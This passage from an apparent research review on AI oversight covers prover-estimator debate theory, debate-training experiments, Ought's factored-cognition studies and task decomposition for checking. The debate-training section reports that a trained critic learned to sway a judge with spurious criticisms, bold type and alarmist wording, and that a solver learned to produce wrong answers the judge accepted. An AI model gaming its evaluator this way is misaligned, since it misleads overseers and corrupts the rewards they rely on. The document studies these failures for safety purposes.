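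Bob no longer has to choose where to descend.

### Why it is enough to spread the doubt

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to work. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and assigns 10% to each of the ten combinations in which a single subclaim is false. These figures are consistent, because none of the ten combinations makes the main claim true, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. Bob's figures imply that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, and Alice has to bet against one of those probabilities. The table shows her average reward if a person then judges that subclaim.

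| What Alice knows | Her bet | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about where the flaw is | 90% is too low | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 |
| Nothing about where the flaw is | 90% is too high | 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0 |
| That this subclaim is true | 90% is too low | 0.1 |
| That this subclaim is false | 90% is too high | 0.9 |

Alice can profit only from knowledge that Bob lacks. If she hides the flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she has no such knowledge to bet on. She could divide the chosen subclaim into ten smaller ones, but Bob can spread his doubt across those too, giving each a 99% chance of being true.

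Bob has to give a joint distribution rather than ten separate estimates of 90%. Treated as independent, those estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten subclaims are true, as in the earlier example, and Alice could collect the difference by saying that his 0% for the main claim was too low.

Flaws in real arguments are seldom hidden so evenly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce figures that, on average over many questions, she can't tell from the true answers. The proof begins with a Bob who treats all combinations as equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's abilities can tell his figures from the true answers, the proof adjusts the figures against that test and repeats the check. The number of adjustments needed is limited. Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob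 of limited size exists, but training would still have to find him.

The limit on Bob's size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that Alice may still pick up on average. The exponential factor arises because Bob has to handle 2^q combinations of answers in each round.

| Subclaims per round | Combinations of answers | q × 2^(3q) |
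|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | about 160,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 11 billion |

These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might need far less. But the theory supports dividing an argument into only a few subclaims at a time, so a large argument needs many rounds.

### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, so the main claim is true. Bob says the main claim is certainly false, and again spreads his doubt so that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim, so Alice can win very little from him at the next step.

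To be safe from this, Alice needs an argument in which a big lie about the claim requires a fairly big lie about at least one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. Let z be the list of true answers to the q subclaims, and let M(z) be the answer that the rule gives for the claim. Let z′ be a random list of answers in which each answer, taken alone, differs from the true one with a probability of at most ε. The division is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε above zero and every such z′,

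P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

The number ρ therefore limits how much doubt can grow from the subclaims to the claim, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

A conjunctive argument with q true subclaims has ρ = q. The chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is no more than the sum of each subclaim's chance of being wrong, which is at most q × ε. Bob's trick reaches this limit because ten errors of 10% add up to certainty that the claim is false.

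A majority vote is more stable than a conjunction. Suppose Alice claims that more than half of 12 studies show that a drug works, and eight of them do. Her claim fails only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If Bob picks two of the eight at random and calls them wrong, the doubt about each study is 25%, but the doubt about her claim is 100%, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4, because the expected number of wrong studies among the eight is at most 8 × ε, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 8 × ε / 2, or 4 × ε. With 1,200 studies and the same two-thirds majority, ρ is still 4, while a conjunction of 1,200 claims would have ρ = 1,200.

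The protocol multiplies the reward by ρ from one round to the next, so that Alice gains more from catching Bob late than she loses from his earlier lies. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the first round has a weight of 1/16, the second 1/4, and the human judgement 1. At the start, Alice also receives 1/64 times the probability that Bob gives to her answer. If her answer is right and Bob gives it only 20%, his figure is 80 percentage points too low, and she loses 0.8/64, or 0.0125. Bob then gives the subclaims probabilities that are as accurate as possible without contradicting his lie.

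| | Majority-like argument, ρ = 4 | All ten subclaims needed, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's error about the main claim | 80 points | 80 points |
| His error about the subclaim Alice picks | 20 points | 8 points |
| His error one level further down | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| What Alice gains from the human judgement | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| What she lost at the start | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

Lying lowers Bob's score by 0.0375 in the stable argument but raises it by 0.0045 in the conjunctive one, even though Alice tells the truth throughout and always picks the subclaim where his answer is furthest from the truth.

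### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. The first, *completeness*, concerns an honest Alice. If, on nearly all questions, she can answer every subclaim that could come up and her divisions are ρ-stable, then on nearly all questions she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

*Soundness* limits what Alice can earn by lying. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob within the size limit who keeps her average reward to at most

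(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/64 (about 0.016), while one who is right 70% of the time earns at most about 0.011 plus η. To separate the two, η has to be much smaller than 1/64, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². Every extra round divides the rewards by four, so η must shrink by the same factor, which multiplies 1/η² by 16.

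The judge therefore can't tell from the protocol who is right in any one debate. The protocol's rewards favour correct answers on average, and training on those rewards is supposed to teach Alice to give them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice settles on a strategy first, Bob then learns the best reply to it, and Alice's strategy is the best available to her, she answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time, where ε is a chosen error level. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy, but only if Alice lacks an answerable argument on at most about two questions in a million and lacks a stable argument on at most about two in a million.

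Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how many debates a developer must run before training has anything to learn from. In the old game, a Bob who can't locate a single flaw picks one of q subclaims at random in each of d rounds, so he reaches the flaw once in about q^d debates. In the new game, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play is about 1/ρ^d, so they estimate that about ρ^d debates are enough. For a majority vote of six studies with four in favour, q = 6 and ρ = 4, so with five rounds the new game needs about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates and the old game about 6⁵ = 7,776. For a conjunction, ρ equals q, so the new game needs about as many debates as the old one.

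### The error in the 2025 version

The first version of prover-estimator debate, from 2025, defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found that this made the main theorem wrong. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, which describe each subclaim taken alone.

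Suppose each of the eight favourable studies among the 12 has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the earlier ones were wrong. Because this limit applies to conditional probabilities, it keeps the errors from clustering. The chance that at least two are wrong, which would overturn the majority, is then at most about 19%. With 120 studies, 80 of them favourable, the chance of overturning the majority is at most about 0.01%.

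Suppose we know only that each study, taken alone, has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The studies may then all fail together, as the ten safety studies with a shared assumption did, and the chance of overturning the majority can reach 40% however many studies there are. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) had described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in every subclaim might justify 95% confidence in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, 90% confidence in each favourable study guarantees only 60% confidence in the majority.

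### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she can't reliably earn the honest reward, and the protocol treats her much like a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They consider it reasonable for questions that rest on fuzzy judgements, where one should distrust a conclusion that depends on getting many imprecise claims exactly right.

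Alice needs only one stable argument, so training should push her to look for one. In software, she could write enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts each test. To defend the flood barrier's $4.0 million cost, she could cite a dozen comparable walls, most of which cost about that much, instead of relying on a chain of calculations that must all be right.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case where this approach fails, because they usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs that a computer checks, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They don't know whether most important questions can be divided this way.

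When the 2025 version appeared, a commenter asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excluded any structure where errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument. She added that stability trades off against compactness, and that the important thing is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is dishonest while exploring the tree. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but a long conjunction is still as much of a problem as before.

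Irving replied with a third requirement, that Alice must be able to answer the subclaims. Without this requirement, she could make almost any problem stable by rewriting it in an algebraic form with plenty of supporting evidence, but neither debater could work out whether the evidence was true.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes why she didn't consider the result a bigger advance. He wondered whether she doubted the practical value of proving only that a small enough Bob exists. She answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, where the problem was to tell one class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones as well as to keep the judge from being fooled. She thought one way forward would be a protocol that recognises whether the debaters would know which branch held a flaw if there were one. They would know this for the short proof that a number has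 factors, but not for the claim that it has none in a million ranges.

Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and only they can see the proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

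Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving said the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways that Bob can't counter. Charlie Steiner raised the case of judges who are consistently biased, for example because they find cheerful claims more probable. Alice writes and picks the subclaims, so she could lead Bob to a point where he has to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue that the protocol doesn't settle.

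### What training has shown

Researchers have so far trained models on a much simpler kind of debate. One copy of a model solves a maths problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker model reads both and decides whether the answer is right. Training rewards the solver when the judge accepts the answer and the critic when the judge rejects it. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure the results.

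Wells and others reported such an experiment in July 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) says that the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Both can happen at once because a misled judge may still favour right solutions. For example, with invented figures, if the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour it. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and others weakened it by cutting its hidden reasoning short.

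Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems, similar to those in a competition for strong high-school students. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a smaller judge that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

| What the solver's reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
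| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the solver's accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy held up. This matters on tasks where nobody knows the answers, because trainers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop there. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a turn for the solver to reply to the critic made up for this.

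These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate. Even with the limit, it tried to impress the judge with bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They mostly tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They worry more that a short limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

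*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles without training the debaters. The critic improved the verdicts only when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped, but in trained models with an especially weak judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after models had trained to win debates. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

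None of these experiments tests doubly-efficient or prover-estimator debate. In the maths experiments, the judge reads the whole solution, so nobody has to descend through a tree of subclaims, and the critic can object in general terms without naming a step or giving a probability. The solutions are also short, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. As in prover-estimator debate, though, one side proposes and the other only evaluates.

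For a closer test, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend taking the estimator's probabilities from the model itself, either by sampling its answer several times or by using the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". They also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

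## How well has piecewise work and evaluation done in experiments?

In the debate experiments with maths problems, the judge could read the whole solution. The research non-profit Ought ran experiments between 2018 and 2020 in which participants had too little time, or saw too little text, to take in the whole task. Ought used human participants because the language models of the time could not reason well enough about open-ended questions.

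### Programming in ten-minute shifts

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers took turns writing programs to solve puzzles, from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical insight and working code. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, make notes in a shared document and start the program. A second player, who was new to the puzzle, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

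The 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes, so many relays would have ended unfinished even if handing over had taken no time. Ought noted in a December 2018 progress update that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Because nobody timed people working alone for comparison, Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of puzzle than one person working alone.

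How the relays failed is more informative than how often they failed. Each player's work depended on all the code and notes before it. Players were allowed to read everything, but they often couldn't do so in ten minutes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job that required no understanding of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

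The longest relay passed through 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on it. Their final program still had a line that handled the first digit of a number wrongly. To find the error, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and later players had no more time to do that than earlier ones. Adding more people with equally short turns doesn't give any of them the wide view of the work that some checks need.

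Some relays went well. On the Prize Strings puzzle, players quickly built on one another's code and got the answer in three attempts. Ought's update lists habits that seemed to help, such as writing a test for each subproblem and using part of one's turn to prepare the next player's turn. A test for the part of the program that handled digits might have let someone who didn't understand the rest find the faulty line. But the players were mostly strangers with little practice, and Ought did not measure how much these habits improved the results.

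### Trees that would not finish

People working in a relay don't have to divide the problem. In a second series of experiments, Ought used an app in which each person saw a single question and could ask subquestions, but never saw the rest of the tree of questions. Groups of seven to ten people met online for seven one-hour sessions and spent most of them on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They generally had 90 seconds for each question or subquestion.

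A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The sessions ended after an hour, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It also suspected the 90-second limit made people frantic, and it came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write. At the time, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

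To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that seemed least in doubt. This let the other participants concentrate on the difficult branches, but any success then depended on guessing correctly which branches were easy. One wrong guess could matter, since the relay with 41 players had failed because of a single line.

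In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that there is little point in having novices reproduce good answers if experts can already produce them, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In the new game, a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave answers, one honest and the other plausible but wrong, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Each question got two new answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

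Each verdict here depends on the verdicts below it, so the dependencies form a tree. These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought then had the two experts pick one branch to explore, and each conceded the rest of the tree to the other. Debate saves work in the same way, and it also relies on an expert who knows where the disagreement is.

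By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this kind of evaluation worked reliably. It had hoped players would discover good ways to divide questions as they competed, but their tactics mostly exploited the rules of the game or the quirks of album reviews. Ought's own staff found it hard to do better.

### Judging one step of an argument

For its next experiment, Ought fixed the trees in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), a staff member read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence or subclaims shown. The arguments were conjunctive, meaning that the whole argument failed if any step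 failed.

At least four people judged each step, and their estimates varied so widely that Ought had to choose a rule for combining them. After seeing the data, Ought chose the rule separately for each row of the table, to accept as many true claims as possible while ensuring that at least 80% of the accepted claims were true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
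|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A tree of subclaims, judged step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The 69% accuracy is modest, since rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. It was achieved with a very strict rule, which let roughly the most sceptical judge of each step decide whether the step passed. Under a more ordinary rule, which ignored the lowest quarter of the judges' estimates and required the next lowest to be above 50%, accuracy fell to 59%.

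The strict rule is safe, but it rejects many sound arguments when the argument is conjunctive. The trees had 4.2 steps on average. If each step of a sound argument independently had an 81% chance of passing, only about 41% of sound arguments would pass as a whole, which is close to the 10 in 24 that passed. Deeper trees would need much more reliable judges.

Judges also missed faults in how the subclaims fit together. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. One subclaim was that the reviewer discussed the film's politics, and another was that he was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected his excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice the gap. The opposing expert couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals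 could only be quotations and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

In another case, the false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Several remarks scattered through the review implied that the characters were adults, but no 200-character quotation contained enough of these remarks to settle the matter. Judging the claim required the whole review, and the decomposition had room for only a few short excerpts.

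The design leaves open whether deeper trees help. Judges of the two-level trees sometimes saw more text than judges of the one-level trees, and the gap between 65% and 69% is too small to mean much with about 50 arguments. The people who wrote the claims also knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. Ought wanted to try trees of depth five and questions about whole collections of books, but it finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

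### Early experiments with language models

Researchers then gave language models the work that Ought's participants had done. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. The people whose feedback trained it could compare summaries of one piece at a time without reading the whole book.

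The dependencies between subtasks almost formed a tree. Because a passage often makes sense only to a reader who knows what came before, the model also received summaries of the earlier text. It received nothing about later text, even though a detail that looks trivial in chapter 2 may explain the ending.

People who had read the books rated the summaries out of seven. About 5% of the model's summaries scored six, the typical score for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored five. Many of the rest read like lists of events without a story connecting them. The individual summaries could be accurate and still leave out how the book's events were connected.

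Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a different benefit of decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A person who checks unfaithful reasoning step by step learns little about the answer, because the answer may not depend on those steps. To test faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed. They also put misleading hints in the prompt.

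| Method | How the model reasons | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | It writes out its reasoning and then answers | Highest | Lowest |
| Decomposition in one text | It writes subquestions and answers them in the same text | Middle | Middle |
| Factored decomposition | It answers each subquestion separately, without seeing the main question | Lowest | Highest |

A model that isn't shown the main question can't slant its answer to a subquestion to fit a conclusion it has already reached. But it also lacks any context the subquestion leaves out, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy. The main questions needed only a few subanswers, so the trees of subquestions were shallow and had few links between branches.

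In an arithmetic test from the time of GPT-3, reported on EleutherAI's blog, both wrong answers and malformed ones became more common as the expressions became more deeply nested and so required longer chains of steps. A mistake at any step made the final answer wrong.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by correcting errors at every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The stack has to be moved to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models asked for the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

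Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, assigns each move to a fresh copy of a model and gives it only the information needed for that move. The copy returns the move and the new position of the disks, and the system passes that position to the next copy. Before accepting a move, the system generates answers for that step repeatedly until one is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is then

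1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The next table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, assuming that the answers are independent and that p is the same for every move.

| Errors in single answers | Lead required (k) | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero |
| 1% | 3 | 34% |
| 1% | 4 | 99% |
| 10% | 8 | 98% |

With an error rate of 1% and a required lead of four, the system needs just over four answers per move on average, because the first four usually agree. As the required lead, k, increases, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls exponentially, while the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to k. This is why MAKER could finish the puzzle without an error using relatively small models that don't reason at length before they answer.

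The vote only works on small pieces. At an error rate of 1% per move, a piece of 69 moves would contain a mistake slightly more than half the time. Voting also fails on any move where the model usually makes the same mistake. If single answers to a move are right only 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of the right move to about 16%, and one such move in a million is enough to ruin the result. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards answers whose form suggests that the model is confused, because a badly formatted answer is more likely to contain bad reasoning.

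The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suits this method unusually well. Its steps depend on one another in a chain, as they did in Ought's relay, but a newcomer can quickly understand the whole state of the work because it is just the positions of 20 disks, whereas a relay player inherited a program and pages of notes. Each move also has one right answer, so a computer can count votes by looking for exact matches, and nothing discovered later requires a change of plan.

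Meyerson and colleagues also take the division into steps as given, and call it an open question how to find good divisions automatically. Their result is strong evidence that native errors need not accumulate over a very long chain if someone has already specified every step and what it needs to know. It gives no evidence about missing dependencies. If a hundred copies of a model are asked "What does a flood wall cost per square metre?" without being told the wall's height, they may all answer $2,000, and the vote will confirm a price for walls of the wrong height.

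Current models show a similar pattern when they evaluate work. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2 found about as many errors in maths solutions when it checked them piece by piece as when it read them in one go. It found fewer errors piece by piece in medical reasoning, where steps depend on one another in unstated ways.

### Do hard problems come apart?

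Critics of factored cognition think Ought's results confirm what anyone who has worked in a company already knows, that most hard intellectual problems can't in practice be split into parts that people solve separately. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of the whole. The best fix for a fault in a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about lasers won't think of it. The critics expect the project would collapse if a manager replaced the ten engineers with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

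The critics also point to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but together they will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. An overseer working with an AI system more expert than they are is in much the same position. People have had centuries to solve this problem and plenty of money to gain from solving it, but the critics see no general solution.

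The critics accept that some work divides well, such as production on an assembly line. They object to relying on decomposition as the main way of making AI safe, because every important subproblem would then have to divide too, and one that didn't could spoil the result. They add that the successes come from tasks that were easy to divide and whose division was supplied in advance. This is true of the Towers of Hanoi and of the puzzles on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018, where a hand-written program supplied the subquestions.

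Defenders answer that Ought's trees were tiny and the turns very short. Iterated amplification is supposed to approximate a tree too large for any group of people to form. If each person asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels contains about 10³⁰ people. Nobody expected a few dozen volunteers to solve hard problems in ten-minute turns without further techniques, and from early on the plan included larger trees with learned or automated strategies. Copies of one model would also have advantages over strangers. Developers could work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, and the copies would have no career or departmental interests to protect.

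The critics are not persuaded that a larger tree would work better. Real organisations tend to coordinate worse as they grow, and one could excuse almost any failure by saying that the trend will reverse at a scale nobody has tried. A larger tree also produces more messages that are persuasive but wrong. People at each level pass on what convinces them, so the answer that reaches the top may be the most convincing of a vast number, even if everyone is honest.

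The relay can't settle this dispute, because both sides expected it to go badly. At least one defender had predicted before it began that a hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as a person working alone. If, to use invented figures, the critics thought failure 99% likely and the defenders 90%, the failure favours the critics by a factor of only 1.1. The film-review experiment is a better test of what an overseer needs, since its participants judge arguments instead of producing them, but its results are too weak and too dependent on the scoring rule to support either side much.

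There is far more evidence from companies, and it gives an overseer reason to doubt that an unfamiliar problem will be easy to divide well. But that evidence is mainly about producing work rather than checking it. The engineers have to discover that the algorithm needs changing, whereas a reviewer only has to follow the written reasons for changing it. The contract is a harder case for the defenders, because the owner has to judge whether clauses she doesn't fully understand give her what she wants.

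The defenders' case also has a gap, because none of these experiments shows that deeper trees improve results on a task whose parts depend on each other. Larger trees with better strategies are still only a proposal. Ought found good strategies hard to devise, and concluded in 2019 that a few people would need to concentrate on devising them instead of working on them now and then. Until somebody demonstrates such an improvement, an overseer has reason to trust piecewise checking on well-specified chains, but little reason to trust it on a safety assessment or a research plan.

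The improvements Ought lists come close to describing an experiment that would show which side is right. One group of people would write the claims and another would build the trees, every judge would read the same amount of text, and the researchers would fix the scoring rule in advance. They could then compare trees of depth one to five with a single reader who has the same total time. The claims would need evidence that conflicts across branches, as the height and price of the flood barrier do, because both sides predict good results on independent branches.

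## How should a task be divided so that its parts can be checked?

MAKER could solve the million-move puzzle because its designers already had a division into moves and a program that could compare the answers for each move. Most tasks come with neither, so an overseer has to choose a division herself. A division that makes the work easy to do may leave parts that nobody can check.

### Choosing the checks first

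*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule called *contract-first decomposition*. Under this rule, a person or an AI system may delegate a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify its result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator divides the subtask again, until every part has a check that somebody can carry out, such as an automated test, a formal proof or a review by a qualified expert.

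In the flood-barrier estimate, nobody can directly verify that the barrier will cost $4.0 million, so the overseer has to divide the claim. She doesn't need to divide the multiplication 4.0 m × 500 m any further, because anyone with a calculator can check it. "Find the price per square metre" is too vague to assign, because a reviewer couldn't tell which quotes should count. If the contract instead requires the price of a wall 4.0 m high, supported by three quotes for walls of that height, the reviewer can reject quotes for two-metre walls. Having to specify what counts as a correct price gives the overseer a reason to think about the height, though she could still forget it.

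Under the proposal, whoever divides the task also drafts several ways to divide it, estimates each one's cost and chance of success, and keeps the rejected ones in case circumstances change. If a part fails its check, they can adjust how the work is done, give it to someone else or divide the task again. If the failed part is critical and its effects can't be undone, they must stop or call in a person.

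Tomašev and colleagues present this as a framework for others to build on, not a method they have tested. Its weak point is the assumption that a task divided far enough will yield parts that someone can verify. The 0.8 m safety margin could be divided into the chance of a higher flood and the damage it would do, but someone would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable. For tasks like this, Tomašev and colleagues rely on trusted workers, expensive supervision or a person who says what they want. They also accept that reviewers may disagree even with a precise list of criteria.

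### Refusing a split

An overseer has good reason to reject a division of the task if nobody can verify the parts. If she accepts it, the finished work may come with a long record of passed checks even though the answer rests on guesses.

The rule would have helped in the earlier example, where a person tested whether a number is prime by asking copies of a model about a million ranges of possible factors. Nobody could verify a "no" for any range, so contract-first decomposition would have ruled out this division before the copies answered any questions. The person would have had to look for another division, such as the calculations in a standard test for primes, which a computer can repeat.

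Sometimes the whole is easier to check than its parts. An overseer can confirm that a finished timetable obeys every rule, but she can't say whether putting one task on Tuesday was right until she knows where the other tasks went. In that case, she should let one worker produce the whole timetable and then check it herself.

### Dividing by treewidth

Contract-first decomposition gives a rule for when to stop dividing a task, but not for where to divide it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*, choose where to divide it using treewidth, the measure described earlier of how much someone must consider at once. Their method, ACONIC, first turns a task into variables and rules. In their example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are free in the morning too. The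 variables are the meeting times, and the rules are that people can meet only when they are free and that Alice can't be in two meetings at once. If an assistant books Charlie for the afternoon, Alice has no time left to meet Bob.

A program then sorts the variables into the overlapping groups that define treewidth, and the language model works on one group at a time.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles written as stories. The model assigned values to the variables over several rounds, and a program reported to it whether any condition was broken. One version of the test gave the model every condition in each round, while the other gave it only the conditions in the group that contained the broken one. Giving it only that group raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% with Llama 3 70B.

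The second test, Spider, requires the model to write a database query that answers a question posed in English. Spider's databases have up to 37 tables, and the model has to work out which ones to connect. ACONIC gave the model a few connected tables at a time, along with the query it had written so far. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points.

These results show that a model can do better when it sees less of a task, provided that the task is divided according to its dependencies. They measure how often the model found a solution, but checking a solution was never difficult in these puzzles, whatever the treewidth. Treewidth is more useful to an overseer whose check requires a search, such as confirming that no better plan exists.

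Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary software can already solve both kinds of problem. They also say many practical tasks can't be written completely as rules, because the request is ambiguous or the context is fuzzy. ACONIC can only group the dependencies it is given, so it wouldn't detect a missing one, such as the link between the barrier's height and its price.

### Letting the model name the dependencies

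*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RDD, in which a language model divides the problem and states the dependencies itself. In one example, the problem is to find out who is married to the Sultan of Brunei's brother. The model writes three labelled subproblems: who the Sultan is (P-1), who the brother of the person named in P-1 is (P-2), and who is married to the person named in P-2 (P-3). A program runs them in order and pastes each answer into the next question. The copies of the model that answer the subproblems are not given the original question, so each subproblem has to contain everything they need. Finally, the model merges the answers.

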